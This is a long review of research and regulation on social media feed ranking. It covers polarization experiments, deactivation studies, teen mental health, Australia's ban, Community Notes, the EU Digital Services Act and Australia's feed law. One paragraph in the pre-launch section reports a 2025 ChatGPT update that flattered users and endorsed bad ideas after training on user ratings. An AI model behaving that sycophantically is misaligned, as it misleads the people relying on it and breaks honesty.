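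Politics also takes up much more of the feed on X than on Facebook. The median American's Facebook feed in 2020 was about 7% political. Nearly half the posts Gauthier and colleagues collected from X were political, as were about a third of those in Piccardi and colleagues' study, which admitted only people who saw some politics. A change to political posts therefore affects much more of the feed on X. Stray and colleagues' results offer tentative evidence that effects are larger on X. Among participants who hadn't used X in the weeks before the test, the estimated fall in polarization was about half as large, though too uncertain to distinguish from either zero or the full effect.

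Most people in the Meta experiments had used a ranked feed for years, like the people whose ranking Gauthier and colleagues switched off, and neither group's opinions changed. If the accounts people find through a ranked feed continue to influence them, then removing the ranking is a poor test of its original effect. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this also explains why a 2018 experiment that took people off Facebook altogether reduced polarization, since leaving also cuts people off from the accounts they follow. Nyhan and colleagues report mild evidence against this explanation. They found no sign that their treatment worked differently on people who had joined Facebook more recently and so had less time to pick up such accounts.

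The results also depend on what the researchers asked about. People form their feelings about the two parties over a lifetime, while many had only recently formed a view on the investigations of Trump. A shift of opinion in one direction also doesn't necessarily widen the gap between the parties, which is how X's ranking could move opinions to the right without raising affective polarization.

Two experiments on X in 2023 seem to conflict. In February, Milli and colleagues' participants felt worse about the other side just after reading tweets the ranking had picked. That summer, seven weeks of the ranked feed left Gauthier and colleagues' participants no more polarized than seven weeks of the chronological one. The most likely reason is that such feelings fade rather than build up from day to day. If so, the two-degree shifts that Piccardi and colleagues measured may last only as long as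 the changed feed does. The longer trial by Stray and colleagues is somewhat reassuring, because its rankings were still having an effect after several months.

All the effects are small. Researchers often express them as years of polarization in the United States, where the gap in warmth between the parties has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year. By that measure, Stray and colleagues reversed two and a half years of polarization and Piccardi and colleagues about three. This comparison makes small effects sound large. The two figures also measure slightly different things, since one covers feelings about both parties and the other only feelings about opponents. But a platform could apply a new ranking to all its users and keep it running, while most other ways of improving relations between the parties can't be used so widely or for so long.

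### Effects on everyone else

Each of these experiments changed the feeds of only a tiny share of users. If participants become calmer and repost fewer attacks, most of the people who benefit are followers outside the study. The extensions also worked only on computers, so participants in Stray and colleagues' study still saw their usual feeds on their phones.

Because the trials changed so few feeds, they also gave politicians and other people who post little reason to write differently. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to be more powerful than their trial because it would include these missing effects. They may be right, since less polarized people tend to share less polarizing material. But writers would also learn to exploit the new formula. The Jigsaw software originally had a seventh positive rating, for nuance, which the researchers dropped because it mostly rewarded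 long comments. On a platform that used that rating, people would soon have made their hostile posts longer to rank higher. An attack on immigrants that opens with a personal story and a few respectful phrases might do well under the remaining six.

To measure such effects, a platform would have to choose whole communities at random, such as cities or language groups whose members mostly talk to each other, and change the ranking for everyone in them. Even a large company might have too few separate communities for a precise answer. Facebook has changed its ranking for entire countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar, but it seems to have picked them because they were dangerous. Comparing them with calmer countries would therefore not separate the effect of the new ranking from the effect of the danger.

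## Surveys and experiments in leaving the platforms

Outside researchers can rarely get a platform to change its ranking for a whole city, but they can pay people to stop using the platform and compare them with people who carry on. These deactivation experiments remove friends' news, groups, advertisements and ranking all at once, so they test whether people are better off with the platform than without it, a broader question than how to order a feed.

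### A month without Facebook

Before the 2018 US midterm elections, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much they would want to be paid to give up the site for four weeks (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2020). About 61% named a price below $102. The researchers paid a random group of these people $102 to stay off Facebook and let the rest keep using it.

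The people who left gained about an hour a day, and spent more time watching television alone and with family and friends. They followed the news less closely and knew less about it. Their opinions on political issues moved 0.10 standard deviations closer to the other side's, but the change in their feelings about the two parties was too small to distinguish from zero. Their well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a person in the middle of a group of 100 up about four places.

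Several weeks after the payments ended, participants who had been paid to leave Facebook for a month were still using it about a fifth less than the control group, though many had missed it. The American Economic Association quotes Hunt Allcott as saying participants wanted an average of $180 to quit for a month, which he took as a sign of how much Facebook adds to people's lives. After a month away, they valued Facebook $14 to $18 less.

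People felt slightly better without Facebook, yet they wanted a lot of money to give it up. One explanation is that Facebook provides things a mood questionnaire doesn't measure, such as a way to organise a club. Another is that people overestimate how much they would miss it. The price they asked fell after a month away, which suggests that some did, but it fell by no more than about a tenth, so overestimation explains only a little of the $180.

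### Six weeks before the 2020 election

In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger version with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. It was part of the same collaboration with Meta that produced the chronological-feed experiment. The researchers offered a random 27% of users $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before election day. The others got $25 to stay off for only the first week, so that both groups experienced leaving. The comparison covers the remaining five weeks.

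People who left Facebook again knew less about the news, by 0.098 standard deviations, or nearly a fifth of the gap between participants with and without a college degree. They were less likely to know, for example, that undercover agents had foiled a militia's plot to kidnap the governor of Michigan. They were also less likely to believe three false statements, including one that millions of fraudulent ballots had been cast. But their improvement on the full set of true and false statements fell short of the study's threshold for significance. People seem to have learned about real events from Facebook and, less certainly, some of them came to believe false claims because of it.

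Leaving either platform reduced affective polarization by about 0.03 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. If the estimate is right, the reduction equals about a year and a half of the long-term rise in the United States. The study ruled out effects on issue polarization larger than 0.04 standard deviations, so it did not replicate the 2018 result. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people hear about a presidential campaign from so many sources that removing one matters less. They also asked about different issues than the 2018 study did.

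Political participation fell, mostly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer petitions online, as expected once they had lost the place where they did so. The experiment detected no change in turnout. Its uncertainty range extends about 1.6 percentage points either way, so it could not have detected an effect as small as the 0.39 points that Bond and colleagues found with 60 million people.

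The most contentious result is that people who left Facebook were slightly less likely to report voting for Donald Trump, a difference equal to 1.3% of his voters switching to Joe Biden. The result narrowly missed the threshold for statistical significance that the researchers had set in advance, and participants' opinions of Trump barely changed, so it may well be due to chance. But an effect of that size would matter in a close election.

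A companion paper, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), reports that people who deactivated their accounts felt slightly happier and less anxious and depressed, by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. These effects are smaller than in 2018 but in the same direction, as is the finding from Meta's unpublished Project Mercury. All three studies' results could partly reflect participants' expectations, although the 2020 study reduced this problem by having the control group deactivate for a week.

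### What one person's absence can and can't reveal

Fewer than 1 in 500 of the Facebook users Meta invited ended up in the 2020 study. It left out people who wouldn't give up the site for $150, who may be those who benefit most from it or have the least control over their use.

Participants also kept using other social media. Control-group members who let the researchers track their phones spent about 43 minutes a day on the Facebook app. People who left Facebook spent about a quarter of that time on Instagram, other social apps and news apps instead. Those who left Instagram moved more than half of their Instagram time to other social apps. Both groups could still use Messenger and WhatsApp, so they kept much of their contact with friends.

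These experiments also can't separate the effects of ranking from those of the rest of the platform. Suppose a ranked feed makes people more hostile to the other party, while pictures of a politically mixed group of old classmates make them less so. Someone who leaves Facebook loses both, so the two effects could cancel out and the researcher would see no change. The chronological-feed experiments are a better test of ranking because participants could still see their classmates' posts.

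Nejla Asimovic and colleagues paid Facebook users in Bosnia and Herzegovina to leave the platform for the week in July 2019 when the country commemorated the Srebrenica genocide. In *Testing the Effects of Facebook Usage in an Ethnically Polarized Setting* (2021), they report that those who left thought worse of other ethnic groups than those who stayed. The most likely reason is that some had little contact with other groups offline. The study was much smaller than the American ones, but it suggests that less Facebook use doesn't always mean less division.

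Like the feed experiments, deactivation experiments miss any effect that reaches everyone. If Facebook has made politicians nastier, someone who leaves it will still hear them on television.

### Platforms people would pay to abolish

An American student who leaves Instagram while everyone else stays may miss invitations and jokes. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in experiments with college students, using real money. They asked how much students would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram alone, and how much they would pay, or have to be paid, for other people to leave as well.

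In an invented example, a student values a world without TikTok at $0, using TikTok when everyone else does at −$10, and being the only one not using it at −$60.

price of leaving alone = −10 − (−60) = $50

price of everyone leaving = −10 − 0 = −$10

The student would want $50 to leave TikTok while everyone else stayed, but would pay $10 for everyone to leave. An economist who asked only about leaving alone would conclude that TikTok was worth $50 to the student, even though the student would be happier if it didn't exist.

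Many real students gave answers like these. In an early draft, users wanted $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram if others stayed, according to the *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* brief. But they would have paid $28 to leave TikTok together with the others, and $10 to do the same with Instagram. On those figures, the average user would be $87 worse off leaving TikTok alone than leaving with everyone else. The Becker Friedman Institute's *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* reports that students without accounts would pay $67 for others to leave TikTok and $39 for others to leave Instagram.

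The early draft estimated that TikTok made 64% of its active users worse off and Instagram 48%. A later draft lowered the shares to 60% and 46%, according to *I'll pay money to get rid of social media*.

Brookings' *Product market traps in social media* limits its conclusion to the students in the experiment. College students live among people their own age who use the same apps, so being left out probably hurts them more than it would hurt a 50-year-old who uses Facebook to follow a gardening group. People may also like the idea of a temporary shared break more than they would like a permanent one.

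Still, this weakens the argument that people must benefit from a platform because they use it so much. Kleinberg and colleagues had shown that long sessions can come from impulse, and in *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. Bursztyn and colleagues' argument applies even to people who have self-control. A student who weighs the options and opens TikTok every day may be making the best choice available and still wish nobody had the app.

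Friends can't easily fix this by agreeing to quit, because each would be tempted to go back once the others had left. Users in the study valued TikTok 33% more when their peers were on it, so they still valued it about three-quarters as much when their peers were off.

### Social media use and false beliefs

Paying people to leave is expensive, so many researchers follow users over time. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Li, Bond and colleagues, 2026) draws on two large panels of Americans, one during the 2020 election and one during the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers combined repeated surveys with records of what people did online, because people are bad at remembering how long they spend on an app.

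Heavy users of a platform may be more gullible than other people, or less, for reasons unrelated to the platform. Li and colleagues therefore separated differences between people from changes within one person. If Facebook makes people worse at judging claims, someone who uses it more than usual in October should do worse than usual on October's questions. They found no significant within-person link between use of four platforms and a decline in the ability to tell true claims from false ones.

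The result fits earlier work. *Social media's contribution to political misperceptions in U.S. Presidential elections* (Garrett, 2019) found that social media use slightly increased false beliefs about Barack Obama in 2012, mostly among strong partisans, but found no overall effect on beliefs about campaign issues in 2016. Nieman Lab's *Use of social media for news doesn't seem to increase false political* (2022) reports that a study of Mexico's 2021 elections found no significant correlation between false political beliefs and getting news from any of five platforms.

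Panel surveys are weaker evidence of cause than experiments because something else may change along with a person's social media use. An interest in the election, for example, may make someone both scroll more and read the newspaper. The deactivation experiment found hints that Facebook spreads some false beliefs, which is compatible with the panel result if the average effect is small. An average can also hide a few people who are badly misled, since most users see little false news and a small group sees a lot of it.

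### Souring opinion

Public opinion is more negative than these findings. In October 2026 the Pew Research Center published a survey of 37 countries, *Across the Globe, People Increasingly Say Social Media Is Harming Democracy* (Fagan, 2026). The share of people who consider social media bad for democracy had risen in 16 of the 26 countries with earlier figures, according to AsiaOne's *Social media harms democracy by spreading rumours, survey shows* (2026). Americans were among the most negative, but the share calling it harmful was 64%, the same as in 2022, so the change has come from other countries. *Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much* (St. Aubin, 2026) reports another Pew survey, in which about seven in ten Americans said social media companies have too much power in politics and 55% said the same of news outlets.

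Public opinion of social media was at first more favourable than American debates would suggest. In 2022, a median of 57% across 19 richer countries thought social media had been good for democracy, while 35% thought it had been bad, according to PBS's *Social Media Seen as Mostly Good for Democracy Across Many Nations* (2022). By 2023, Pew had surveyed 27 countries, and majorities in 20 of them took the favourable view. That share was highest in Nigeria and Mexico, at 77%, compared with 34% in the United States, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Majorities in most countries surveyed say social media is good for democracy*.

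People in poorer countries such as Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria are still less likely than people in rich countries to see social media as harmful. This may be because a new way to speak in public is worth more where newspapers and broadcasters were fewer or less free, though the surveys don't test that explanation. Many people see both harm and benefit. In the 2026 survey, most thought social media manipulates and divides people, and most also thought it informs them and gives them a voice in politics.

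A 2025 survey of 20,338 American adults found that heavy social media users were more disenchanted with democracy than light users, but also more likely to believe that ordinary citizens can influence what happens in the country, according to Axios' *Super scrollers sour on democracy* (2026). That belief is close to what the early optimists promised, but social media may not have caused it, since people who already feel influential may post more.

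Surveys are the right way to find out whether people like the platforms they use, but a poor way to find out what social media has done to democracy, because nobody can observe that from their own feed. Years of news coverage about leaked documents and lawsuits have surely affected survey answers, and Americans greatly overestimate how many users post abuse.

### The argument about teenagers

Most of the recent lawsuits and laws concern children. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media replaced play and face-to-face friendship in the early 2010s, and that this caused much of the rise in depression and anxiety among teenagers, especially girls. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescents, replied in a *Nature* review that the research doesn't support this. Large studies mostly find small or mixed associations,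 and some find that unhappy teenagers turn to social media rather than becoming unhappy by using it.

Researchers disagree partly about how to interpret the experiments. Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 of them in 2024 and found an average effect on mental health indistinguishable from zero. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch objected that the average combines day-long trials, in which people may mainly feel deprived, with trials lasting weeks, which more often find an improvement. The objection is reasonable, but many of the participants were university students or adults, so under either interpretation the experiments are not strong evidence about 13-year-olds.

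*Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, is the best causal study of young people. Facebook opened to American colleges one at a time from 2004, and the paper compares colleges that had it with colleges still waiting. It estimates that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations, probably because students compared themselves unfavourably with others. Because each college got Facebook all at once, the estimate includes effects on students who didn't join, which deactivation experiments miss. Facebook then had no like button and no engagement-based ranking, so ranking can't have caused the harm, and today's apps could be better or worse.

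In early 2026 critics of Haidt pointed to two new studies. Techdirt's *Two Major Studies, 125,000 Kids* (2026) presents them as evidence that the panic doesn't hold up. One followed about 25,000 pupils in Greater Manchester for three years and found no sign that heavier use led to later anxiety or depression. The other, of about 100,000 Australian pupils, found that moderate users generally reported the best well-being. Both samples are large, but neither study assigned anyone to use social media more or less. Haidt's side also makes weak arguments. Techdirt's *The Kids Are (Mostly) Alright* (2026) mocks him for treating the addiction verdicts against Meta as a victory, and it is right that a jury's finding about one plaintiff doesn't show how social media affects teenagers in general.

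A small average effect is compatible with serious harm to some users. If an app made 5% of teenagers much more depressed and did not affect the rest, the average would barely change. Odgers's criticism is strongest against the claim that social media explains most of the rise in teenage depression. It gives less reason to doubt that particular features harm some children.

### Australia's ban

Haidt also argues that a parent who keeps one child off Instagram isolates that child, while a rule covering all children doesn't. Such a rule took effect in Australia on 10 December 2025. Companies that fail to keep under-16s from holding accounts risk fines of up to A$54.6 million (Nowak, 2026, *What can we learn from Australia's social media ban for teens?*). Australia's online safety regulator announced in January that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts.

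That figure counts accounts, and one teenager may have had several or opened a new one the next day. In a survey before the ban, only one in four young people planned to stop using social media. Some swapped tips for fooling the age checks, such as making a double chin for the camera. Adults like the policy much more, though their support doesn't show that it is working. Pew found that 82% supported the ban, and *What Do Australians Think About Social Media Restrictions for Kids?* (Clancy, 2026) reports that 51% supported it strongly.

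Researchers at Stanford's Social Media Lab are helping the Australian government evaluate its ban on social media accounts for under-16s. Jeff Hancock, who directs the lab, says teenagers feel they have lost, among other things, contact with sports teams, small businesses and grandparents. A good evaluation would count those losses as well as any gain in sleep or mood.

Because the ban covers a whole age group at once, it could reveal effects that can't be seen in a trial where people quit while their friends stay. But it has no randomly chosen control group. Comparing 15-year-olds with 16-year-olds is of limited use, because they go to the same schools, and a 16-year-old whose friends have left Instagram gets less out of it too. If many 15-year-olds keep their accounts, finding little improvement could mean either that social media does little harm or that the ban didn't reduce its use enough.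 The ban also removes both chronological and ranked feeds, so even a clear improvement wouldn't show that ranking had been the problem.

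## What the record suggests for deploying recommender systems

Australia's ban takes under-16s off social media, but everyone else will still use feeds that a company has to put in order. The studies and leaked documents suggest several things companies could do differently when introducing or changing a ranking system, though each has drawbacks. They also help evaluate alternatives to engagement-based ranking and the laws governments have begun to write about it.

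### Before launch

Facebook's staff had just over a month to choose the weights for "meaningful social interactions", and by that November they were circulating a memo about outrage. A replay test might have caught part of the problem. A company that stores its predictions for the posts it has shown can recompute last week's feeds under new weights and have reviewers read the posts that move up. In the invented example of the holiday photo and the political insult, the order flipped when the weight on a reply passed 4, and the company could see that in a replay before any user saw the new feed. The test takes a few days and some reviewers. The company still needs a trial on real people, because a replay can't show how users and publishers will respond to the new order.

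The trial also has to measure the harm that staff are worried about. OpenAI learned this in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, after training it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the ratings had weakened another training signal that had limited flattery. Its A/B tests had looked good because the users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and relied on the A/B results. It has since said it will block a launch over such problems even when the A/B tests look good. A social media company could adopt the same rule for hostility, though it would sometimes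 delay a harmless product because a few reviewers were uneasy.

A company can also hold back recommendations in a language until it employs reviewers who read it. A language with 5 million users would need about 15 reviewers at the ratio Facebook reached in Myanmar in autumn 2018, after years with too few Burmese reviewers. Nobody has shown that this ratio is enough, and advertising in a poor country may not pay for the reviewers. If the company stayed away, people there would lose a way to speak and organise. It could instead start with a plain feed of followed accounts and add recommendations once the staff are in place, though that would not have stopped Myanmar's chain messages.

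### Keeping a comparison group

Short tests miss slow changes, so it helps to leave a random group of users on the old system for months or years, as Twitter did when it introduced ranking in 2016.

TikTok's experience shows the risk of withholding a safety feature from a control group. *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026) describes a confidential company document that Bloomberg had reported on. TikTok had changed its algorithm to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, but withheld the change from about 10% of users. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the group at 15 million Americans. It included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who killed himself in February 2022. In the two weeks before his death, he had viewed more than 7,500 videos, 73% of which had themes of sadness or personal struggle.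 The review found that the safeguard "did not take effect on this user by design". The document can't establish that the safeguard would have saved him. Two US senators accused TikTok of withholding it to learn whether protecting users would hurt its business.

Comparison groups rarely have to be that big. Suppose a company wants to detect a difference of 0.02 standard deviations in survey answers, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of success. If nearly everyone else has the new system, the number of answers it needs from the comparison group is:

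(2.8 ÷ 0.02)² = 19,600

The 2.8 comes from the significance level and the chance of success. Only studies of very rare outcomes, such as suicide, require millions of people, and withholding a safeguard is hardest to defend when those outcomes are at stake. A company could keep comparison groups for features meant to raise engagement and give safeguards to everyone. It would then know less about how well the safeguards work, but it could recover some of that knowledge by introducing them in different regions in random order over a few weeks.

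### Slow changes and reversals

Comparing users on the old feed with users on the new one can't show how creators have adapted, because both feeds draw on the same posts. Clementson treats ranking as a "selection environment" and wants audits to take account of it. An audit could select several thousand accounts before a ranking change, including parties, publishers and ordinary users, and have readers rate a sample of their posts each month. Facebook had nothing this systematic when BuzzFeed and the Polish party complained. A large company could easily afford the ratings, but they would be hard to interpret, because an election or a war could also make posts angrier. It would help to compare accounts that get most of their readers from recommendations with accounts that don't.

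Withdrawing a bad ranking formula may not undo its effects. When Gauthier and colleagues switched off X's ranking, people's opinions did not change, perhaps because they still followed accounts they had found through it. Changing the formula would also leave people in any extremist groups they had joined through Facebook's recommendations. A company could record which follows and memberships began with a recommendation, and ask users after a reversal whether they want to keep them. Many would say yes, and deleting them without asking would be hard to justify because by then people regard those choices as their own. A slow launch protects users better because it limits how many people follow such accounts or join such groups before anyone notices a problem.

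### Letting outsiders check

Much of the best evidence about Facebook came from its own staff or from academics who needed its permission. Outside access has also shrunk. Twitter ended free access to its data for most researchers in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and academics had used to track public posts.

Some caution about sharing data with researchers is reasonable, because Cambridge Analytica got its Facebook data from an academic who had collected it with a personality quiz. A platform can reduce the risk by letting approved researchers run their analyses on its computers without copying any data out. It could also publish a dated list of ranking changes, which takes almost no work. Readers of the 2020 Facebook experiment would have learned from such a list that the company had altered the control group's feed halfway through.

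### Bridging, and how Community Notes works

Bridging-based ranking gives extra credit for approval from people who usually disagree, whereas engagement-based ranking counts a reaction the same way whoever it comes from. The largest working example of bridging-based ranking is Community Notes, which Twitter started in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts and rate each other's notes. An algorithm then picks the notes everyone sees, but it doesn't order the posts in the feed.

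Stefan Wojcik, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues set out the method in *Birdwatch* (2022). Volunteers rate a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). A program then looks for the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings under this equation:

predicted rating = constant + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The program infers people's viewpoints from their ratings, without being told who is on the left or the right. It adjusts its numbers for viewpoint, leniency and helpfulness until its predictions are close to the real ratings, and people who tend to like the same notes end up with similar viewpoint numbers. It penalises large numbers, and does so five times as heavily for leniency and helpfulness as for viewpoint. So if a shared viewpoint can explain why people liked a note, the program attributes their ratings to viewpoint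 rather than to the note's helpfulness. In the original system, a note appeared publicly once its helpfulness reached 0.40. X has since added further checks.

In an invented example, the constant is 0.3 and the raters are neither lenient nor strict. Ninety have a viewpoint of +1 and ten of −1.

| | Helpfulness | Viewpoint | Rating from the 90 | Rating from the 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
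| Note A | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Note B | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

Note A is more popular, but only note B appears.

Notes work well once people can see them. In *Community Notes Reduce Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online* (2025), Isaac Slaughter, Axel Peytavin and colleagues estimated that a note cut a post's later reposts by about 46%, but its total reposts by only a little over a tenth. Those figures imply that roughly three-quarters of the sharing had already happened when the note appeared. *The Washington Post* found in October 2024 that notes about that year's US election typically took more than 11 hours to appear, and that only 7.4% of the notes volunteers proposed ever appeared.

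Some of the unseen notes were wrong or duplicated others. But the method itself also keeps a correct note hidden if one side refuses to accept the facts. Organised raters can exploit this. In simulations by Bao Tran Truong and colleagues (2025), a minority of 5 to 20% of raters could keep chosen notes from appearing.

Bridging is harder to apply to a whole feed, because a like isn't a considered judgement of helpfulness. The closest test, the Diverse Approval ranking in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, reduced time spent on X and had no clear effect on polarization. Bridging is also in tension with the promise of giving ignored people a voice, because it could hold back a small group's new complaint until many people outside the group approve of it, even if the complaint matters a great deal.

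### Ranking by what people say they value

Platforms that use surveys ask a few users and predict everyone else's answers, because they can't ask every user about every post. Cristos Goodrow of YouTube described how the company does this in *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021). YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time spent watching as well spent if they give it four or five. It trains a model on those answers to predict how other viewers would have responded, and uses the predictions in its ranking alongside clicks, watch time and other signals.

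Using more than predicted engagement to rank content needn't be bad for business. Tom Cunningham and colleagues gathered evidence from people at several platforms for *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024). They concluded that ranking by predicted engagement keeps users coming back, but that adding surveys and measures of quality can keep even more of them. Some of the evidence came from companies, which are more likely to talk about changes that worked.

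Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, write that people's answers about single posts don't generalise well to other posts, and that asking about many posts wears people out. They interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted reliable news but engaged with unreliable posts. Asked to build a news feed for an invented person, the participants chose sources that were more reliable than those in an engagement-maximising feed, and found the result more satisfying. However, the study deliberately excluded people whose choices matched their stated wishes, and people may choose more virtuously for somebody else than for themselves.

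Asking users about broad values avoids having to ask them about each post. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, first released in 2025, that uses the same 19 values as Epstein and colleagues' audit of X. A language model labels the values that each post expresses. Users set a weight for each value, or the system takes the weights from a questionnaire, and it moves posts up or down accordingly. For example, someone could give caring more weight and dominance less.

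The researchers tested this with 141 people and then another 250, using posts from the participants' own X feeds. Participants saw a feed ranked by their values next to X's ranking, without labels, and tried to say which was which. They could tell the two apart, but did less well as they adjusted more values at once. Across 188 feeds, the average correlation between the two rankings (Kendall's tau) was 0.06, which means they put a given pair of posts in the same order about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

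This shows that people can recognise the controls' effects, but not that they would be happier with the result after a month or keep using it. Milli and colleagues' test gives reason for caution, because the tweets people said they wanted to see included their own side's attacks but omitted much of the other side's criticism. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also recognise that a government or company could use the same system to force its values on everybody.

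### Rankers that users choose

In 2020, Francis Fukuyama and colleagues at Stanford proposed a more radical division of labour. The platform would keep hosting posts, but users would choose another company or organisation, such as a church, newspaper or university, to rank them. Fukuyama's group called this ranking layer middleware. With different rankings to choose from, no single company would decide what most people see.

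Bluesky already works roughly like this. When a user opens a custom feed, Bluesky requests a list of posts from the outside service that runs it. The service sends back only the posts' identifying codes, in order, and Bluesky fills in the text and pictures. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues mention two tools, Skyfeed and Graze, that help people make such feeds. This arrangement also let academics test their own rankings on Bluesky during the 2024 election without intercepting anybody's feed.

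Doing the same on Facebook would raise a privacy problem, because a service that ranks your friends' private posts may need to read them, and your friends never agreed to that. Somebody would also have to pay for the ranking. Most people may never choose a ranker. Cunningham and colleagues found that few users touch the controls platforms already offer, and Kim and colleagues cite research in which people struggled to use them well. Middleware therefore does more to limit a company's power over speech than to change what the average person reads. The minority who use it might also pick rankers that favor posts matching their politics.

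### Slowing down sharing

Platforms can also add friction, meaning a small obstacle before someone shares a post. In 2020 Twitter began showing a prompt to people who were about to retweet an article they hadn't opened, asking if they wanted to read it first. It reported that people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt.

In October 2020, before the US election, Twitter began sending anyone who pressed retweet to the quote-tweet box, hoping they would add their own thoughts. Retweets and quote tweets combined fell by 20%. But 45% of the extra quote tweets contained a single word of agreement, and Twitter dropped the change in December.

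Warning users about abusive replies had a smaller effect, but the evidence for it is better. For *Reconsidering Tweets* (2022), Matthew Katsaros, Kathy Yang and Lauren Fratamico randomly chose which Twitter users would see a warning when software flagged their reply as offensive. Users decided not to send about 9% of the replies that triggered a warning and revised 22%, and the warned group posted 6% fewer offensive tweets overall.

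Friction can work where there is no ranking. When WhatsApp limited heavily forwarded messages to one chat at a time in April 2020, it reported a 70% drop in such messages. Friction might therefore have helped with Myanmar's chain messages, or with the pile-ons that formed on Twitter's chronological timeline. But it also slows true and urgent posts. When researchers removed reshares from Facebook feeds in 2020, people saw less untrustworthy material but also much less political news.

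### The Digital Services Act

The European Union has the most developed law in this area. Its Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, applies its strictest rules to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year, and before launching any feature likely to affect those risks critically. The risks include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public debate, health and children. The platforms must take reasonable steps to reduce these risks and pay for an independent audit. They must also offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling the user, report how many moderators they have for each official EU language, and give approved researchers access to data. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover.

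In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Act. Part of the penalty was for obstructing researchers, but none of it was for how X ranks content.

In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design breaches the Digital Services Act, citing its endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The Commission wants TikTok to switch off endless scrolling and adapt its recommender, according to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA*. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" (Daher, 2026).

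The Commission followed this with a preliminary finding in July about protections on minors' accounts and, on 6 November, a third about the "For You" feed. The Commission objects that the more someone watches videos about sadness or body image, the more of them TikTok recommends. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials believe no regulator had directly challenged a big platform's engagement-based ranking before. The officials analysed about 20,000 videos, focusing on ones that were legal and within TikTok's rules because they think the harm comes from repetition. One official said they "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". They also found that pressing "not interested" stops working after a while.

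The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users explicitly ask for instead of on signals such as viewing time. There is good evidence of a gap between what users ask for and what they watch, but explicit requests are scarce, which is why YouTube's engineers trained on completed watches. With this change, TikTok would know much less about new users and might show everyone more of what is generally popular. A proposed EU law, the KIDS Act, is more moderate. It would forbid platforms to rely solely on engagement when recommending things to children, so they could still use viewing time alongside other signals.

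The November findings are not final, and TikTok can still contest them. A case about fraudulent advertisements suggests a weakness in the law's reliance on companies' own reports, because a company can apparently describe the same danger for years before anyone forces it to act. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, says that the risk remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual assessments.

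### Australia's default feed

On 25 November 2026 Australia's parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act, which obliges online services to reduce foreseeable risks of serious harm. Part of the Act concerns feeds. *My feed, My Way* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026) describes a plan under which platforms will have to notify users over 16 and let them choose whether to keep personalised recommendations when they open the app or see only the friends and creators they follow.

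When the draft law appeared, Rintoul's *Social media laws* reported that the Greens and safety campaigners wanted recommendations switched off unless a user turned them on. Most experts also preferred that approach, according to Pearlman's *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (2026). The Greens did win heavier penalties, of up to A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) reports that they also won a right for users to sue.

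Many platforms already have a tab for followed accounts, but it is weaker than a default setting if the app goes back to recommendations on the next visit. An Amsterdam court accepted this argument in October 2025, when it ordered Meta to remember Dutch users' choice of a feed without profiling. Australia has not yet written its rules. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) notes that limiting a feed to followed accounts doesn't settle the order of their posts, although politicians and reporters often call the option chronological.

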